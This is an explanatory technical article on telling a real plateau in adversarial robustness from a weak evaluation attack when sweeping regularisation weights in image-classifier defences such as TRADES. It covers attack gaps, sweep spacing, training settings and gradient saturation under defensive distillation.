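# Telling a real limit of robustness from a weak attack when adversarial accuracy stops rising with the regularisation weight

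## What a flat accuracy curve does and does not show

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. For image classifiers, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice, such as a shift of a few brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel. Many defences add a penalty, multiplied by a regularisation weight λ, to the loss that the network minimises in training. People usually test such a defence with a sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in λ. Measured robustness tends to rise with λ for a while and then level off.

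The curve may level off because the defence has reached its limit, or because the attack used to measure accuracy misses a different share of the adversarial examples at each regularisation weight. In the second case, the networks' real robustness rises or falls while the measured accuracy stays level.

### Threat models and three kinds of accuracy

Robustness can be defined only relative to a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of the evidence concerns a setting where any misclassification counts as success, the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε (an ℓ∞ bound), and the attacker knows everything about the network and its defence. A common ε for small colour photographs is 8/255, or eight brightness levels.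 The same paper acknowledges that this threat model is "highly limited" as a picture of real attacks. It is still useful because it makes robustness a well-defined quantity.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy, R, is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, including none at all. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines R this way and notes that computing it exactly is generally intractable, because it requires ruling out an error at every allowed point in a space with thousands of dimensions, for each image. Experimenters therefore run a particular attack and report adversarial accuracy, A, which is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under that attack.

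Papers use "adversarial accuracy" to mean different things. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses it for accuracy under one standard gradient attack with a fixed step. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it for accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of three gradient-based attacks and one that only queries the network's outputs. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports a separate adversarial accuracy for each attack and setting tried, and calls R "worst-case adversarial accuracy". Comparing two published figures therefore requires knowing which attack produced each.

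### Training with an attack inside the loss

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

```
min over θ of   E(x,y) [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of   L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

Here θ is the network's parameters, x an image, y its label, δ the perturbation and L the loss. The attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most (the inner maximisation), and the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation (the outer minimisation).

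Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers and evaluators alike approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). One update reads:

```
x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇x L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]
```

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel. The attack moves every pixel by the step size α in that direction, and the projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range. For example, if a pixel's original value is 100 and ε is 8 levels, the pixel must stay between 92 and 108. If it is at 107 and α is 2 levels, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. The attack repeats this for a set number of steps, which is 20 in "PGD-20". The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. A restart is one full run from a new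 random starting point inside the allowed set, and an image counts as broken if any restart breaks it.

How well PGD works depends heavily on the network. Mądry and colleagues tested networks with ordinary or adversarial training, starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients would rarely do better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Mosbach and colleagues attacked a network trained on MNIST handwritten digits with logit squeezing, which penalises large values in the raw class scores. Accuracy under 200-step PGD fell from 39.0% with one start to 5.0% with 10,000 restarts and otherwise identical settings.

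A widely used example of a penalty with a weight is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They begin from an identity: robust error equals natural error plus boundary error, where boundary error is the share of inputs that the network gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The loss has one term for each part:

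```
E(x,y) [ CE( f(x), y ) + λ · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of   KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) ]
```

CE, the cross-entropy, is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's output probabilities move when x becomes x′. Only the first term uses the label, so the KL penalty is small whenever the network gives nearly the same output on both images, even if that output is wrong. Training finds x′ by running PGD on the KL term, starting at a tiny random offset from x because the term's gradient is zero at x.

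The notation is easy to misread because Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ, so a larger λ in their paper means a weaker penalty. Later work mostly calls the weight β. *SORA* (2026) still runs TRADES as a baseline, with β = 6.

In the original paper's sweep on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, increasing the regularisation weight from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, adversarial accuracy was 95.65% at weights of both 4 and 5. The MNIST curve ends in a small plateau, a range of weights over which adversarial accuracy does not change by more than the measurement error.

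### One curve, three histories

At every weight,

```
A(λ) = R(λ) + g(λ),   with g(λ) ≥ 0
```

The attack gap g is the share of test images for which an adversarial example exists but the attack fails to find it. It cannot be negative, because an attack cannot find an adversarial example that does not exist. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls this gap a network's "obscurity" to an attack and defines it as the true adversarial risk minus the risk measured using the attack. If risk is the error rate, this is (1 − R) − (1 − A), or A − R.

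A sweep measures only the sum. The invented figures below, in per cent, all produce a flat curve at 52%.

| Weight λ | A | Constant gap: R, g | Growing gap: R, g | Shrinking gap: R, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 48, 4 | 49, 3 | 20, 32 |
| 3 | 52 | 48, 4 | 44, 8 | 34, 18 |
| 10 | 52 | 48, 4 | 36, 16 | 43, 9 |
| 30 | 52 | 48, 4 | 25, 27 | 48, 4 |

If the gap between measured and true robust accuracy is constant, the defence has levelled off, but at 48% rather than 52%. If the gap grows with λ, each increase makes the network easier to break and the attack worse at finding its failures, so λ = 1 is the best choice. If the gap shrinks, the defence is still improving at λ = 30, and larger values are worth testing.

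The shrinking gap is probably the most harmful case to overlook. Clean accuracy usually falls as the weight rises, so an experimenter who sees a flat robustness curve will sensibly choose the smallest weight on it to keep the extra clean accuracy. In the right-hand column, that choice loses 28 points of true robustness.

Something close to this has happened with TRADES itself. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained three networks at each of three weights on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes:

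| Weight β | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

The network trained with β = 1 looks almost as robust under PGD-10 as the one trained with β = 6, and its clean accuracy is seven points higher. But AutoAttack fools the β = 1 network on nearly every input. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist. They kept the training epoch with the best PGD-10 score, which may have increased the difference by favouring epochs at which PGD happens to fail. AutoAttack accuracy is also only an adversarial accuracy, so it proves only that R is at most 4.8% at β = 1 and that the PGD-10 gap there is at least 24 points. R very likely rises along the sweep, but proving this would require a guaranteed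 lower bound on R at β = 3 or 6.

The gap between accuracy under a weaker attack and under a stronger one can also stay nearly constant. *D2R* (2025) reports that, in its defence with several penalty terms, raising one weight from 20 to 30 moved accuracy from 56.2% to 56.8% under PGD-20 and from 53.5% to 53.9% under AutoAttack. The gap is about 3 points at both weights, which is mild evidence that PGD-20 accuracy follows true robustness over this short range. It isn't evidence about weights far outside the range, such as 1 or 300.

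Penalties can also make the gap between weak-attack and strong-attack accuracy grow, by distorting the loss surface that the attack climbs. Mosbach and colleagues ran the same two attacks on different networks, though they did not sweep the regularisation weight. Switching from default PGD to their strongest version lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on an adversarially trained MNIST network (95.2% to 88.0%) and by 65.6 points on the logit-squeezing network (70.6% to 5.0%). Because the gap varies this much between training methods, a claim that it stays constant as the weight rises needs its own evidence.

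### "No higher than" and "attains"

We can still learn something from a flat accuracy curve when the attack is weak.

Suppose PGD with ten steps and one start gives 52% accuracy at every tested weight. For each of the remaining test images, either the network was already wrong or the attack found a perturbed version, within the allowed bound, that the network misclassifies. A better attack can only add to these errors, so true robust accuracy on that test set is at most 52% at every tested weight. This bound holds only if the perturbations really lie inside the threat model, which a bug in the projection can violate, and the network gives the same answer each time, since a single success against a randomised defence may be luck.

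Even a weak attack can refute a robustness claim. If a defence's inventors claim 60% robust accuracy at λ = 10 on this test set and a ten-step attack gives 52%, the claim is false. The plateau also bears on the robustness ceiling, a limit on true robust accuracy that a given defence, in a given setting, does not exceed at any weight. It shows that none of the tested networks exceeds 52%, but extending that result to untested weights takes a further argument.

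A weak attack cannot establish whether the defence attains 52%, which weight is best, or whether R is flat at all. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested two TRADES networks on CIFAR-10, with weights of 1 and 6, against several attacks. Under an attack based on L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, accuracy was 84.4% at weight 1 and 81.6% at weight 6. Under PGD with 20 steps it was 49.1% and 56.6%, and using 1,000 steps lowered it by only about another 0.2 points. All of these figures are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy. However, the L-BFGS figures are within about four points of the networks' clean accuracies (88.6% and 84.9%), so they mostly reflect accuracy on unaltered images. If the PGD figures are anywhere near the true robust accuracies, the L-BFGS figures rank the two weights in the wrong order.

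The same caution applies to comparisons between defences. If one plateaus at 52% and another at 55%, these figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the first defence may still be the better one. To show that the second is better, the experimenter needs a lower bound on its robust accuracy that is above 52%.

### Noise and failed training

A curve can also look flat because the measurement is too coarse to show a slope. The bound of 52% is exact for the images tested, but applying it to images in general introduces sampling error. At an accuracy near 52%, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 10,000), or about half a point, with 10,000 test images, and about 1.6 points with the 1,000 images that Mosbach and colleagues used. A slow rise is therefore easy to mistake for a plateau when the test set is small. At the top of the CIFAR-10 sweep by Zhang and colleagues, raising the weight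 from 4 to 5 added 0.39 points, with stated spreads of 0.19 and 0.33 on the two values, so the result could be read as either a plateau or a slow rise.

Robustness can vary widely between training runs. Li and colleagues trained TRADES at β = 3 with identical settings and different random seeds. One network had 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while another had 28.7% and 10.4%, so the two attacks rank the networks in opposite orders. For seven in ten seeds, PGD-10 was markedly weaker than an attack that uses no gradients. With only one run per regularisation weight, the accuracy curve could be flat, rise or fall by chance.

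Failed training can also produce a flat curve. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained against a one-step attack stays accurate under that attack but loses nearly all robustness to others. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a case from FGSM training at ε = 8/255 with 84.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Adding a penalty does not always prevent this. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), networks trained with an ℓ2 penalty still lost their robustness late in training. If every run in a sweep fails this way, accuracy under a good attack will stay near zero at every penalty weight, and the curve will not show what the penalty could do under sounder training.

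Very large weights bring the opposite failure, in which the network gives the same output for every image. Such a network has zero TRADES penalty, and Zhang and colleagues show in a toy problem that the solution tends to a constant classifier as the weight grows without limit. With ten equally common classes, this classifier would score 10% on clean images and 10% under any attack. Here R really is flat and g is zero, and the low clean accuracy makes the collapse obvious.

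### The order of work

These possibilities suggest an order for the checks. The experimenter should first check the range of weights, the number of seeds and the training settings, and confirm that training succeeded at every weight, because a stronger attack cannot make failed runs informative. The next step is to ask how this particular penalty might weaken an attack, since the answer guides the design of an adaptive attack, which is one built against the defence under test. The experimenter should then run the strengthened attack at every weight, not only the apparent best, because the gap between measured and true robustness may change with the weight. After that, the experimenter should test for signs that the attack is still failing.

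Much of this overlaps with the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who warn that their items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that a useless defence could satisfy all of them. If the network is small enough, it therefore helps to bound R from below with verified accuracy, the share of test images that a verification method proves robust. It makes sense to look for the cause, and then to report the sweep with every weight and attack setting, only when attack and verification results both indicate that the defence has levelled off.

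## Choosing the range and settings of a sweep

A flat stretch of an accuracy curve means little unless the sweep also covers weights at which accuracy changes. Those weights can lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, depending on the defence and its implementation. Training settings such as the learning rate can affect robustness as much as the penalty does.

### Spacing the weights

Each training step moves the network's parameters against the gradient ∇L + λ∇P, where L is the classification loss and P the penalty. The penalty's influence depends on the length of λ∇P relative to that of ∇L. Suppose ∇L and λ∇P are equally long at λ = 0.01, and the lengths of ∇L and ∇P stay fixed. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 then raises the penalty's share of their combined length from 50% to 91%. Adding the same 0.09 to a weight of 10 leaves the share at 99.9%. Equal ratios between weights are therefore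 more useful than equal differences, which is why experimenters space weights evenly in the logarithm. If ten weights were spaced evenly in λ itself from 0.001 to 100, none would fall between 0.001 and 11.

The same arithmetic gives a rough number of weights to use. The penalty's share rises from 10% to 90% as λ grows 81-fold, or nearly two factors of ten. One weight per factor of ten puts about two points in that range, too few to locate a bend. Two per factor of ten (1, 3, 10, 30) put about four there, enough for a first pass.

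Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) used this spacing in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* to try 14 weights from 0.00001 to 30. Their penalty limits how strongly the network amplifies a small change to each training image. They picked the weight at which clean accuracy roughly matched that of an adversarially trained network, which was 0.03 for a seven-layer network and 0.3 for a larger one on the same dataset. A weight copied from a paper with a different network can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

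Robustness can also change a lot between neighbouring points on a coarse grid. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) varied weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under PGD-10 by about 7 percentage points. An earlier study by Rice, Wong and Kolter had used one value per factor of ten, starting at 0.0005, and a grid that coarse can miss such a change.

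The second pass should therefore add a weight on each side of any bend in the curve, at the geometric mean of the two neighbouring grid values. If the curve bends near 3 on a grid of 1, 3 and 10, the new weights are √(1 × 3) ≈ 1.7 and √(3 × 10) ≈ 5.5. Refinement can stop when adversarial accuracy differs less between neighbouring weights than between repeated runs at the same weight.

### The same λ in different code

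Take a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, and one programmer may sum the 3,072 squared derivatives where another averages them. The units of the input matter even more. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, each derivative is 255 times smaller and its square 65,025 times smaller. The following weights all have the same effect:

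| How the code computes the penalty | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|
| Sum over pixels, inputs from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Average over pixels, inputs from 0 to 1 | 3,072 |
| Sum over pixels, inputs from 0 to 255 | 65,025 |
| Average over pixels, inputs from 0 to 255 | about 200 million |

With the code in the last row, even a wide sweep from 0.01 to 100 covers only 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ on the scale of the first row. The curve will probably be flat because the penalty never has any effect.

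The size of a penalty on the network's outputs, such as the divergence term in TRADES, depends on how it is averaged, but not on pixel units as long as ε changes with them. Zhang and colleagues divide both terms of the TRADES loss by the number of images in the batch. If someone averages the classification loss over a batch of 128 images but sums the penalty, a nominal weight of 1 acts like 128. Averaging the divergence over the classes as well makes it ten times smaller on CIFAR-10 and a hundred times smaller on CIFAR-100.

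The meaning of a weight can also depend on the perturbation size. Roth and colleagues' penalty can be written either as a squared amplification factor or as the squared change in output when the input moves by ε. For small ε, a weight λ on the squared change is equivalent to a weight λε² on the squared factor. The two weights differ by a factor of about three at ε = 1.75, which Roth and colleagues use for perturbations of bounded Euclidean length, and by a factor of about a thousand at ε = 8/255.

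Network depth can matter too. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, sum a penalty over one direction for each nonlinear layer. Their MNIST network has three such layers, but the method requires them to rewrite its two max-pooling steps as four more, so the sum has seven terms. They also reset the weight at every training step:

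```
λ(k) = 0.01 × L(k) / R(k)
```

If the weight is set to λ(k) = 0.01·L/R, where L is the classification loss and R is the penalty, the weighted penalty always equals 1% of the classification loss. The code must treat λ(k) as a constant when it computes gradients, since otherwise R cancels and the penalty has no effect. The sweep should vary the base value, 0.01, which isn't comparable with a fixed λ because the actual weight grows as R shrinks during training.

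Logging the values of L and P and the lengths of their gradients at every regularisation weight shows whether the penalty had any influence, whatever the units.

### What each objective tends to as the weight grows

Limits tell the experimenter what shape of curve to expect. One result holds for any penalty. Let θa minimise L + aP and θb minimise L + bP, with b > a. By definition,

```
L(θa) + a·P(θa)  ≤  L(θb) + a·P(θb)
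L(θb) + b·P(θb)  ≤  L(θa) + b·P(θa)
```

Adding the two lines gives (b − a)(P(θb) − P(θa)) ≤ 0, so the penalty cannot rise as the weight increases. It follows from the first line that the classification loss cannot fall. Many penalties are zero for a network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 1/10 on every image. The total loss of that network is its cross-entropy, ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The minimiser can't have a higher total loss, so its penalty is at most 2.3/λ. These results hold for exact minimisers, which a real training run may not reach.

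**Size of parameters or scores.** A penalty on the squared parameters is zero only when every parameter is zero, and the network then gives the same output for every image. If the classes are equally common and the network has at least two layers, a finite λ is enough to cause this collapse. Near zero, the output grows at most with the square of the parameters, apart from a constant offset that doesn't help when classes are equally common. Moving the parameters away from zero therefore lowers the classification loss by at most a fixed multiple of the penalty. Once λ exceeds that multiple, zero is the best solution and accuracy is at chance. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and variance, delays the collapse because it cancels the size of the parameters before it.

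A penalty on the squared class scores also leads to a constant output as its weight λ grows, but accuracy can hold at much larger weights. When λ is large, the scores that minimise cross-entropy plus λ times their squared length for one image are roughly 0.45/λ for the right class and −0.05/λ for each of the other nine. At λ = 100 these are 0.0045 and −0.0005. The right class still has the highest score, so a network that could fit every image this way would keep its accuracy at any finite weight. Accuracy falls to chance in the limit, or earlier if the network cannot maintain such small differences.

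The TRADES penalty, which measures the divergence between clean and perturbed outputs, is zero for any function that is constant within distance ε of each image. The constant can differ from image to image. If every two images of different classes differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel, the regions around them don't overlap, so a function can assign the right label throughout each region with zero penalty and an arbitrarily small classification loss. By the argument above, the limit on the training data is then an accurate robust classifier, provided that the network can represent it.

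The constant classifier in Zhang and colleagues' toy problem arises because the classes touch. The inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1, and the label alternates every ε. The perturbation regions around the inputs overlap across the whole interval, so a function that is constant on each region must be constant everywhere. The constant classifier has 50% error with or without an attack, while the classifier with no clean error has 100% robust error. If a real TRADES network collapses to a constant prediction at a large weight, the objective alone doesn't explain it unless the dataset's classes are similarly close. The network may be too small, or training may have reached the constant solution because it was easier to find.

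Some objectives mix clean and adversarial losses in the form L(clean) + λL(adversarial). Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change the minimiser, and it makes the adversarial share λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% at λ = 10, 99% at 100 and 99.9% at 1,000. The objective therefore approaches pure adversarial training as λ grows, and adversarial accuracy plateaus. True robust accuracy should level off too, because the networks at λ = 100 and 1,000 are trained on nearly the same objective. The level it reaches depends on how well adversarial training works in that setting.

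Adversarial logit pairing has two weights that need separate sweep ranges. In the loss as Zhang and colleagues write it, one weight mixes the clean and adversarial classification losses, running from 0 to 1 and ending at pure adversarial training. The other multiplies the distance between the logits for the clean and adversarial images and has no fixed upper limit.

A network can have a low gradient penalty at the data points without being robust. Suppose the score of the correct class exceeds the others by 1 − (t/0.01)² when the input moves a distance t in some direction. The slope is zero at the original image, but the label changes once t passes 0.01, which is well within an ε of 8/255 ≈ 0.031. Greater confidence alone can also lower the penalty. In a two-class problem where the correct class's score is higher by 1, multiplying both scores by ten leaves every decision unchanged but makes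 the gradient of the cross-entropy about 590 times smaller.

Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and found 95.3% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. This agrees with the argument but doesn't test it well, because their ordinary network of the same architecture also had 95.3% clean accuracy, so the weight may have been too small to matter. Roth and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of such penalties to the fact that the gradient of the loss is only one direction, and often not the one in which the network amplifies changes most. When they penalised the strongest direction, the networks were as robust as adversarially trained ones with similar clean accuracy. Their penalty, too, could in principle be zero for a non-robust function, but their trained networks stayed nearly linear out to the training ε, so this mattered little in that experiment.

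### Setting the two ends

The sweep should start at λ = 0, or at a weight where clean and adversarial accuracy match their values at λ = 0. Without this baseline, nobody can tell how much of the measured robustness comes from the penalty.

The largest weight to try depends on the objective. For a penalty on parameters or scores, the sweep should continue until clean accuracy falls sharply, so that it shows where any plateau ends. For a mixture of losses, pure adversarial training corresponds to an infinite weight, and the sweep can stop when its results match those of a pure adversarial run. TRADES has no equivalent run, because training on the penalty alone ignores the labels. The best available test is to raise the weight until clean accuracy collapses or the penalty on training images stops falling. For a gradient penalty, the sweep should continue until the logged penalty is a tiny fraction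 of its value at λ = 0. If adversarial accuracy is still flat by then, larger weights are unlikely to help.

### A plateau caused by projection

Roth and colleagues report that robustness also plateaus as a different parameter increases, the step size α of the attack used in adversarial training. They trained networks with different values of α and kept ε fixed. Robustness rose with α at first, then stayed nearly flat even at very large values.

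Under an ℓ∞ bound, every step size α of at least 2ε gives the same attack, because the projection step removes any overshoot. Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels and the gradient is positive for some pixel. A step of 16 moves the pixel from anywhere between −8 and +8 relative to its original value to +8 or beyond, and the projection returns it to +8. A step of 160 has the same result. Each step therefore jumps to a corner of the allowed box, chosen by the signs of the current gradient. Under a Euclidean bound, large step sizes give only approximately the same attack, because the previous position still has a small influence that shrinks in proportion to 1/α.

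Beyond a known point the parameter has no effect, so the flat curve does not show whether adversarial training has reached its limit. A regularisation weight has no such point, except in objectives such as the mixture of losses, where its effect saturates.

### Settings that shift robustness

Pang and colleagues compared the settings in published adversarial training code and found that two common sets gave robust accuracies about 5 points apart on CIFAR-10. One set came from the TRADES code and the other from Rice, Wong and Kolter. The sets differ in weight decay, the random start of the training attack, and whether batch normalisation uses the current batch's statistics or stored averages while the attack runs.

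Weight decay seems to cause most of the difference. For one network, WRN-34-10, they report:

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, so it does not show that the setting is poor. Switching the batch-normalisation mode changed PGD-10 accuracy by at most about 0.6 points across six architectures, though it changed clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. The effect of batch size depends on the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 56.6% to 50.2%. Raising the learning rate fourfold then increased it to 55.5%.

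TRADES is also sensitive to weight decay. When Pang and colleagues retrained it with a value of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on the network and the other settings.

Keeping these settings constant isn't always enough, because changing λ can have the same effect as changing the settings. In L(clean) + λL(adversarial), raising λ from 0 to 4 makes the total weight on the losses five times larger. With stochastic gradient descent, this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by five and dividing the weight decay by five. The two changes may partly cancel, but neither should be part of a test of λ. Dividing the whole loss by 1 + λ removes both. Other penalties have no exact correction, so it makes sense to retune the learning rate and weight decay at a low, a middle and a high weight, and to check whether the curve keeps its shape.

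The training attack needs the same care. Pang and colleagues tried a published trick that stops this attack early on some training images. In one version, clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.6% and PGD-10 accuracy barely changed (53.6% to 53.2%), but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.5% to 46.0%.

### Checkpoints and seeds

Robust accuracy often peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines as the network overfits. Pang and colleagues found that the decline starts earlier with smaller weight decay, and the regularisation weight could also affect when it starts. If every run stops at the same epoch, the sweep may compare one network at its peak with another well past it.

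A fairer rule is to save checkpoints during each run and keep the one with the best adversarial accuracy on validation images held out from the training set. Choosing on the test images inflates the result. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their measurement errors independent, the best score would beat the average by about 1.5 standard errors, or around 0.8 points at 52% accuracy with 10,000 images. Checkpoints from one run are evaluated on the same images and share much of their training, so the real bias is probably smaller. The validation attack should be stronger than the fast one used in training, or the rule may select epochs at which the fast attack fails.

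Li and colleagues found that TRADES in particular can be unstable, so a sweep also needs several seeds. One seed per weight is reasonable for the coarse pass, but the weights at the ends of the range and around the bend need at least three. Reporting only the best seed is risky. Johnson and Rim chose their final network from 25 random initialisations by validation accuracy. At small perturbations it matched adversarially trained networks to within fourteen test images, and they acknowledge that such margins need replication across seeds.

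### Reading the TRADES sweep

Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity table shows how these points apply to a published sweep. It has ten weights and applies one 20-step attack to all of them. The last column below, calculated from their CIFAR-10 figures, divides each gain by the number of doublings in λ since the previous row:

| Weight | Clean | PGD-20 | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
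| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 11.2 |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 87.1% | 44.2% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 1.2 |

Six of the ten weights lie between 0.1 and 1, and the last four are 2, 3, 4 and 5. The final steps are short on a logarithmic scale, which makes the curve look flatter than it is. The step from 4 to 5 is only a third of a doubling, and its gain is about as large as the noise. Scaled to a full doubling, the uncertainty in that gain is about 1.2 points, so the curve may still be rising as fast as it did from 2 to 4.

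The range is also narrow. It covers a factor of 50, has no run at zero, and ends while clean accuracy is still far from collapse. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that weights from 1 to 10 work well, and they use 6 in later experiments, although the largest weight in the table is 5. They also describe the method as "not very sensitive" to the weight, although between 1 and 5, adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by 6 points and clean accuracy falls by 5.3.

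The CIFAR-10 sweep uses a ResNet-18, while the main results use the larger WRN-34-10. PGD-20 accuracy in that sweep rises by 2.9 points per doubling of the weight between 1 and 6, so it may still have been rising at 6. The MNIST sweep uses ε = 0.1, while the main experiments use ε = 0.3 and a different network, so we can't infer from the small plateau at weights 4 and 5 where the curve would flatten in the main setting. Adding weights of 0, 10, 30 and 100, on the network and ε of the main experiments, would show whether accuracy levels off and how it changes after that.

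## How a change in the regularisation weight can weaken an attack

A gradient attack follows the slope of the loss around each image, so whether the attack gap g(λ) grows or shrinks along a sweep depends on how the penalty changes that loss.

### Confident networks and vanishing gradients

Take a network with two classes. Let the margin m be the score, or logit, of the correct class minus that of the other class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss and its slope are

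```
L(m)  = ln(1 + e^(−m))
dL/dm = −1 / (1 + e^m)
```

The gradient that reaches the image is this slope times the gradient of m with respect to the pixels. For large margins it shrinks roughly as e^(−m). A network that only becomes more confident therefore has smaller gradients but the same R.

In exact arithmetic this would not hinder PGD under an ℓ∞ bound, because the update uses only the gradient's sign. However, most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds. The software computes one derivative per score, the class's probability minus its label: p − 1 for the correct class and 1 − p, computed as a separate small probability, for the other. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so p rounds to exactly 1 once m passes about 17.3. Near zero the numbers lie much closer together:

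| Margin m | Exact size of slope | 32-bit derivative, correct class | 32-bit derivative, other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | −6.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

At a margin of 20, the derivative with respect to the right class's score is zero, so an attack can use the gradient to raise the wrong class's score but not to lower the right one's. The derivative with respect to the wrong class's score keeps its full precision until the margin reaches about 87, where it falls below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest number that the 32-bit format holds at full precision. Below that, some hardware keeps less precise values down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, or a margin of about 103, and some replaces them with zero. A network with a single output and a sigmoid has only one derivative, so for images of the class labelled 1 the whole gradient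 is zero from a margin of about 17.3.

Attacks under a Euclidean bound can fail earlier, because they divide the gradient by its length. Computing the length requires squaring the gradient's entries, and if these are near 10⁻²², their squares are near 10⁻⁴⁴ and may round to zero. If the code adds a constant such as 10⁻¹⁰ to the length to avoid dividing by zero, the attack then takes tiny steps.

### The distillation temperature sweep

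Defensive distillation, an early defence, shows what saturation can do to a sweep. Its adjustable number is a temperature T instead of a penalty weight. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, divide the scores z by T inside the softmax:

```
softmax(z, T)_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)
```

Defensive distillation trains a first network at a high temperature T, then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network with the same architecture and T. Setting the temperature back to 1 at deployment makes the second network's predictions more confident, as Papernot and McDaniel (2016) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*.

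When Papernot and colleagues raised the temperature T from 1 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. To support this result, they showed that the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input are inversely proportional to T, so a network trained at a higher temperature should be less sensitive to small changes in the image.

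That argument holds only if the scores stay fixed while T rises, but training changes them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) summarises Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's explanation that training at T and testing at 1 makes the inputs to the softmax about T times larger. If training produces a margin of 5 after the division by T, the margin at test time is 5T. It passes 17.3 at T ≈ 3.5 and 87 at T ≈ 17.5. At T = 100 it is 500, and the wrong class's probability, about 10⁻²¹⁷, is far too small for a 32-bit number to represent. The original attack chose pixels by the derivatives of these probabilities, which were also close to zero.

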